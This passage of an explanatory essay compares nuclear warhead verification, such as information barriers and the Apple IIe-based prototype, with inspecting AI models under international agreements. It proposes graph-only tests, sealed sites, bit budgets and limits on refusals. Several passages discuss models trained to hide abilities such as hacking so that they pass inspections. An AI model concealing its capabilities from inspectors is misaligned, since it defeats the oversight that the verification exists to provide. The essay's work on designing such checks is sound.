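Langner and colleagues specified a simple instrument that an inspector could operate only through a few switches. It had no hard drive, kept its software in read-only memory, and cut its own power if anyone opened it, which erased the secret readings. They also called for removing every unnecessary software function. This helped both sides, because a smaller program had fewer ways to mishandle secret data and was easier for the inspector to examine. A graph language with a short list of permitted operations should have the same two benefits.

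The UK–Norway Initiative (2012) began similar research in 2007, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) describes two prototypes, one built in each country from a jointly agreed design. The device showed a green light if it detected fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and a red light if it didn't. It ran on batteries and used cheap parts that anyone could buy. The exercise used cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, in place of plutonium, so neither country risked revealing a real secret.

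### One device that both sides must trust

Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that the two sides need different things from an information barrier. The host, whose warhead is being measured, has to know that the device leaks nothing, even when it malfunctions. The inspector has to know that the device's indicator light reflects a real measurement and that the host hasn't installed a hidden switch.

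An inspector might want to take the device apart after the inspection, but the host would worry that it still contained secret readings. Under the Trilateral Initiative, each device had to come from the country that would use it, and that country's security officials had to certify it. Shea called authentication, the inspector's check that such a device gave true readings, the IAEA's most challenging task.

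Langner and colleagues had a partial solution, an instrument with two modes. In open mode, the inspector could see all the raw data from an unclassified sample. In secure mode, the inspector saw only a yes or no. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was on, so an inspector who had watched it work properly in open mode had some reason to trust it in secure mode. Two states could similarly run a model inspection on an open-weight model with every number visible, then use the same software on the secret model and release only the answer.

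But secure mode made faults hard to diagnose. Two prototypes had intermittent problems only in secure mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. An owner who replaces every error message with "no result" would create the same difficulty. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host, through a one-way connection so that the host could not tamper with the device.

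By 2019, after almost thirty years of work, no inspection device had satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser blamed electronics that were too complicated to trust. They built their own prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a large replica from individual transistors. It's also implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

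The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If Mᵢ is the count in range i and Tᵢ is the template's count, the difference is

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

If a template has only two ranges, with counts of 100 and 400, a measurement of 110 and 390 scores 100/100 + 100/400 = 1.25, while one of 200 and 300 scores 100 + 25 = 125. With a limit of 100, which Kütt and Glaser chose arbitrarily, the first passes and the second fails. In 150 measurements of each, the prototype clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. Each measurement took two or three minutes. The test showed that such old hardware can make this comparison, although it involved no warhead and no opponent trying to cheat.

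Kowitt, Moore and colleagues have since built a proof of concept from separate analog parts (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). It counts neutrons only in selected energy ranges, so it never records the full spectrum, which could reveal a warhead's design.

The device that releases the final answer from the owner's site might handle only a few bits a day, so it could be almost as simple as an Apple IIe, although a language model can't run on one. Both states could examine that device completely, even if they could never do so with the processors that produce the answer. This is an extrapolation from the warhead work. Such a device would help the owner more than the inspector, who also needs to trust whatever produces the answer.

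### Refusing a request while answering the concern

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. Under the treaty's managed access rules, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking for substances listed in the treaty. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

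An owner could treat a request about a model similarly. Suppose the inspector wants to run a probe for a suspicious pattern on every layer and receive a score for each. The owner refuses because the number of scores would reveal the number of layers. It could instead offer to run the same probe on every layer and report only whether any score passed an agreed threshold. The inspector would still learn whether the model showed the pattern, but not in which layers.

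Høibråten reports an exercise in which Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of Torland and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, who came to watch Torland dismantle a mock bomb. The hosts made the inspectors change clothes and pass through a metal detector, escorted them everywhere and gave them numbered notepads. The hosts also covered some objects and controlled all the measuring equipment. In 2010, the two countries swapped roles for a shorter exercise with more realistic security. They concluded that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security site, although the procedures would be elaborate.

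Several of the lessons apply to models. The hosts had to consider what separate pieces of information would reveal together, as a model's owner does when it keeps a running total of released bits. Health and safety rules often limited the inspectors most, and an owner could cite computer security in the same way, sincerely or as an excuse. The participants concluded that the host shared responsibility for making the inspection effective. But Britain and Norway both wanted the exercise to succeed, and a state with something to hide would not want an inspection of its model to succeed.

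A right to inspect is also of little use if nobody invokes it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the suspected violator had a great-power patron. They propose automatic triggers for AI inspections, so that they don't depend on one state being willing to accuse another.

### Where the comparison with warheads fails

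Warhead inspectors can settle the wording of their one question (three in the Trilateral Initiative) years in advance because plutonium does not change, but model inspectors have many questions and don't know all of them at the start. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a model inspector must judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. The chemical weapons treaty's 1997 procedures largely still work, but procedures for inspecting models would need continual revision because AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months.

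The owner of a model can also train it to pass a known test. A host could build a fake warhead, but it can't make plutonium give off less radiation when an inspector is present. A short, permanent list of questions is therefore much less useful for inspecting models than for inspecting warheads.

An inspector also has more control over what leaks from a model than over what leaks from a warhead. A radiation detector only records what the warhead emits, but an inspector who can edit a model's activations can choose edits that reveal particular weights. This extra flexibility makes model tests useful, but it also increases the risk to the model's owner.

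Warhead barriers do not have a record of success either. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement has been in force anywhere since the New START treaty expired. But states have accepted intrusive inspections when the question was narrow. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked what left the gate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues attribute the treaty's success partly to an instrument for checking the missiles, which engineers began developing years before the signing. This precedent is encouraging for a restricted language that both states develop early, but it is little evidence of whether a rival would accept open-ended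 tests.

### What the AI verification studies propose

Studies of AI verification mostly handle changes to tests by having both sides approve the code. Harack and colleagues (2025) describe an arrangement in which the owner and inspector can each read the code before it runs in an enclave, but neither can see the other's data. The owner can refuse any test.

They recognise that an owner who has read a test can prepare for it. They expect "a kind of dance", in which the two sides keep proposing other ways to settle the matter, and they don't know where it would end. The owner can have good reason to be cautious. In one of their examples, an inspector tests whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and the answer exposes a weakness in the owner's military.

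For disputes that software can't settle, Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors in a neutral data centre that both states monitor. An assessor could examine secret material and report one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the building. Nobody can erase a person's memory, so in an extreme case the assessors might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations, but Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine secret source code at controlled sites.

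Two of their suggestions relate closely to the choice of notation. They recommend "strict and modular coding practices" to keep programs manageable. They also suggest a tight specification for test code, so that a reviewer could replace parts of a secret test with public equivalents and see whether the test still behaved as declared. Both would make ordinary code easier to check, but a restricted language goes further by removing some operations altogether.

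Scher and Thiergart also propose that enclaves run only code both states have approved. The states could approve either a graph or a Python program, so the proposal leaves the choice of notation open. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat testing a declared model as one part of a larger system. They describe six layers of verification, ranging from chip security features and data-centre monitoring devices to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The research challenges they highlight mostly concern building and securing the monitoring equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a way to record all traffic in and out of a data centre and explicitly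 leave compliance tests to others.

These studies therefore concentrate on where code runs, who approves it and how to know what a data centre has been doing. They leave open whether inspectors should write graphs or programs, but they give one reason to accept a less expressive language, which is that other checks may catch what it misses. A whistleblower, for example, might expose an ability that no graph could find. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheating owner with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has only a 1% chance of evading both. This assumes that the checks are independent, but an owner who is hiding an ability would presumably try to defeat all of them together.

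### Six conditions for acceptance

The following conditions are inferred from these proposals, the arms control cases, and the leaks and failed tests in earlier sections. They are not an agreed standard, and governments might weigh them differently.

The owner needs:

- Bounded leakage. It must know beforehand the maximum number of bits that can leave in each test and in total. It also needs some control over which design secrets those bits might describe.
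- No damage. A test must not change the original model, disrupt the owner's other systems or leave anything behind.
- A checkable system. The owner's engineers must be able to examine everything that protects the model, in the time available.

The inspector needs:

- Coverage. It must be able to look for the main ways of hiding an ability and follow up on odd results.
- Surprise. The owner must not learn the details of a test early enough to prepare the model for it.
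- No silent veto. The owner may refuse a test, but it must not be able to hide the refusal or make it free.

The table applies these conditions to four designs, each of which uses a copy of the model at the owner's site and has an output budget. "Reviewed code" means that people read each program before the owner runs it with ordinary isolation. The ratings also come from the analysis, not from measurement.

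| Condition | Graph only | Reviewed code | Unreviewed code in a sealed site | Tiered design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded leakage | Good for weights, fair for design secrets | Fair, because reviewers may miss a hidden channel | Good for weights, poor for design secrets | Good for weights, fair for design secrets |
| No damage | Good | Fair | Fair, and depends on the seal | Fair, with fewer risky runs |
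| Checkable system | Good | Poor, because every program is new | Fair, because the site is complex but stays the same | Fair, because the owner must check two systems |
| Coverage | Fair | Good | Good | Good, but with few runs of wider code |
| Surprise | Poor, unless the inspector can hide some numbers | Poor | Good | Fair for graphs, good for wider code |
| No silent veto | Poor, unless refusals go on record | Poor | Good | Good, if both states honour the record |

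Reviewed code is the worst option for two distrustful states, although mutual approval of code is central to the studies' proposals. An owner who reads the inspector's program learns what the inspector suspects but still can't be sure the program is safe. Running the approved code in an enclave, as the studies propose, would help, but the inspector still couldn't surprise the owner. Review remains useful for protecting design secrets, because the owner may notice that a program is counting layers. It also suits partners who trust each other, as in the 2024 enclave pilot.

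An owner would prefer graphs, while an inspector would prefer unreviewed code. Neither has much reason to accept the other's first choice for every test.

### How a tiered inspection would work

A tiered design would make graphs the default and allow a few unread programs for tests that graphs can't express. This combination is a proposal based on the table, not a scheme that states have tried. It could have these rules:

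1. Before the inspection, the states agree on the permitted operations, the yearly output budget and the subjects that tests may cover.
2. The inspector submits graphs. Software checks each one against the list, and the owner has a few days to run or refuse it.
3. If a graph can't express a test, the inspector may use one of a limited number of program runs. It sends the owner the program's fingerprint, and the program runs unread in a sealed site.
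4. The program can return only "yes", "no" or "no result". The owner releases the answer at a fixed time.
5. Both states keep a record of each refusal, along with the alternative that the owner offered.

Suppose that the yearly budget is 2,000 bits, each graph may return 10 bits and the inspector may run 50 programs. At about 1.6 bits per answer, the programs use 79 bits, which leaves enough for 192 graphs. If the inspector doesn't use all its programs, the owner might let it run a few more graphs instead. But the owner wouldn't let it exchange unused graphs for more programs, because bits from a program the owner hasn't read are riskier.

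Even 79 bits could reveal a few facts about the architecture. The owner could reduce this risk by giving programs access only to the parts of the model that a declared type of test needs. It could also require the inspector to disclose each program after the model is retired.

Suppose an inspector suspects that a model hides its hacking ability. The inspector starts with graphs and finds that a probe for deception responds more strongly to hacking exercises than to other tasks. Next, the inspector wants the model to attempt hundreds of exercises on a simulated computer, with the tools described in many different formats. A graph can't build the computer, so the inspector uses a program run. The program returns "yes" if the model's best score is far above the score the owner declared.

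A "yes" from a program that nobody else has read is weak evidence, because a hostile inspector could submit one that always returns "yes". The owner could reasonably insist that an accusation doesn't count until the inspector discloses the program and repeats the test. The inspector would then lose the element of surprise only for a test that had apparently found something.

Both sides could gain some confidence earlier by running the program on reference models. Shea describes plans for plutonium samples that would alternately pass and fail every test, so that the IAEA could check its instrument. The equivalent would be a set of open-weight models, some trained to hide an ability and some not. A program that gave the same answer for all of them would be useless as evidence. The sealed site would have to prevent the program from identifying the secret model, which is hard if that model is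 much larger than the others.

### The more advanced state has more to lose

The same rules would affect the two states differently. If one state's models are a year ahead, a hundred bits about its methods may be worth far more than a hundred bits about its rival's. The leading state might reject the wider tier altogether, or demand a budget too small for the inspector to do anything useful.

But running unread code is also risky for the less advanced state. The more advanced state probably has better AI systems for finding software flaws, so its programs would be more likely to break out of a sealed site. This might balance the more advanced state's risk of losing more valuable secrets, depending on the size of its lead and the quality of the isolation.

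The states could reduce the problem by excluding some design details from inspection, or by delaying wider tests until a model is several months old. A delay protects fast-changing methods fairly well, but it may let a dangerous model operate untested. Harack and colleagues discuss starting with a few exempt sites or activities and reducing their number over time. They also note that states fear agreements that could suddenly shift power against them, so gradual steps may be easier to accept.

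A small budget doesn't compensate the leader for what it gives up, so the leader would need another reason to join, such as assurance about its rival's models or a concession elsewhere. If it values its lead more than anything it could learn from inspection, no choice of programming language will make the agreement attractive.

### Refusals may become routine

An owner could refuse every awkward test and call each refusal a security precaution. Recording the refusals wouldn't be enough to stop this, because both states might get used to them and accusing a powerful rival is risky.

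The agreement could therefore limit how many tests the owner may refuse. Suppose the inspector submits 200 tests, 30 of which could expose a hidden ability, and the owner may refuse ten. Even if the owner identifies all 30 and uses every refusal on them, 20 will still run. With unlimited refusals, the owner could block all 30. The limit is less effective if the tests are so similar that preparing for one means preparing for all.

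The inspector can also learn from which tests the other state refuses. If 15% of all tests involve hacking but nine of the ten refused tests do, the inspector has a reason to look further. This isn't proof, because a military might have legitimate secrets about hacking, as it might about camouflage.

The inspector, too, could exploit a limit on refusals by submitting outrageous tests until the owner ran out of refusals, and then submitting the test it really wanted to run. To prevent this, the owner could ask a neutral assessor to rule that a test falls outside the agreed subjects, in which case refusing it wouldn't count toward the limit. The inspector would need to trust the assessor, because the assessor would have to see the test.

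Managed access is better than just counting refusals. After refusing a test, the owner would have a fixed time to offer a substitute. It might return one bit instead of ten, run the test on prompts chosen by both sides, or let the inspector use a program that runs inside the sealed site. The record would also show if the inspector rejected every reasonable substitute.

Some refusals would still need consequences. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Harack and colleagues describe a stronger measure, in which both states hold keys to a newly trained model and the owner can't use it until the inspector releases its key. This would give the owner a strong reason to settle disputes, but it would also let a rival delay the owner's most valuable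 product. A leading state would probably accept a presumption of violation more readily than a rival's control over when it can use its own model.

### Both states must trust the interpreter

The interpreter is the software that reads a graph and carries out its operations. With it, the two states don't need to trust each new test, but both have to trust the interpreter itself. If the inspector writes it, the owner may worry about hidden functions. If the owner writes it, the inspector may worry that some operations don't work as described.

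An honest owner could still give a misleading answer if the two states understood an operation differently. For instance, "Get the output of layer 20" might mean the numbers before or after the model rescales them, and a probe trained on one version could fail on the other. The agreement would therefore need to name each operation, define it exactly, and give worked examples.

The states could follow the UK and Norway, which made two prototypes from one design. Each state would write an interpreter from the same specification, and the owner would run both. The owner would release the result if the two answers matched and "no result" if they didn't. After a mismatch, engineers from both countries would try to reproduce the problem on an open-weight model, where they could see all the numbers. The owner would have to review the inspector's interpreter, but only once per version. The states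 could also publish both interpreters and offer rewards for finding flaws, as Harack and colleagues recommend for verification software generally.

Correct interpreters may give different results because computers round numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Such differences are usually tiny in a model, but they could change an answer that falls close to a threshold. The states could fix the order of the arithmetic, which may slow the test, or treat results very close to the threshold as inconclusive.

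The processors underneath are harder to check. Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to examine an advanced chip completely without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Neither state could inspect such a chip as thoroughly as it could inspect the 6502.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on a processor that both sides must trust by using a passive optical splitter. It gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that the line carries only what it should. A similar splitter on the answer line would let the owner check that an inspection released only one bit, even if the interpreter had a flaw. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The inspector could not use the answer-line splitter to check whether the interpreter had run the right test,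 and would still depend on the reference models and the second interpreter for that.

The tiered design adds to this work, because the states would have to trust a sealed site as well as an interpreter. But they could begin with graphs and keep the wider tier closed until teams from both countries had spent some months trying to break out of the site, with an open-weight model in place of the secret one.
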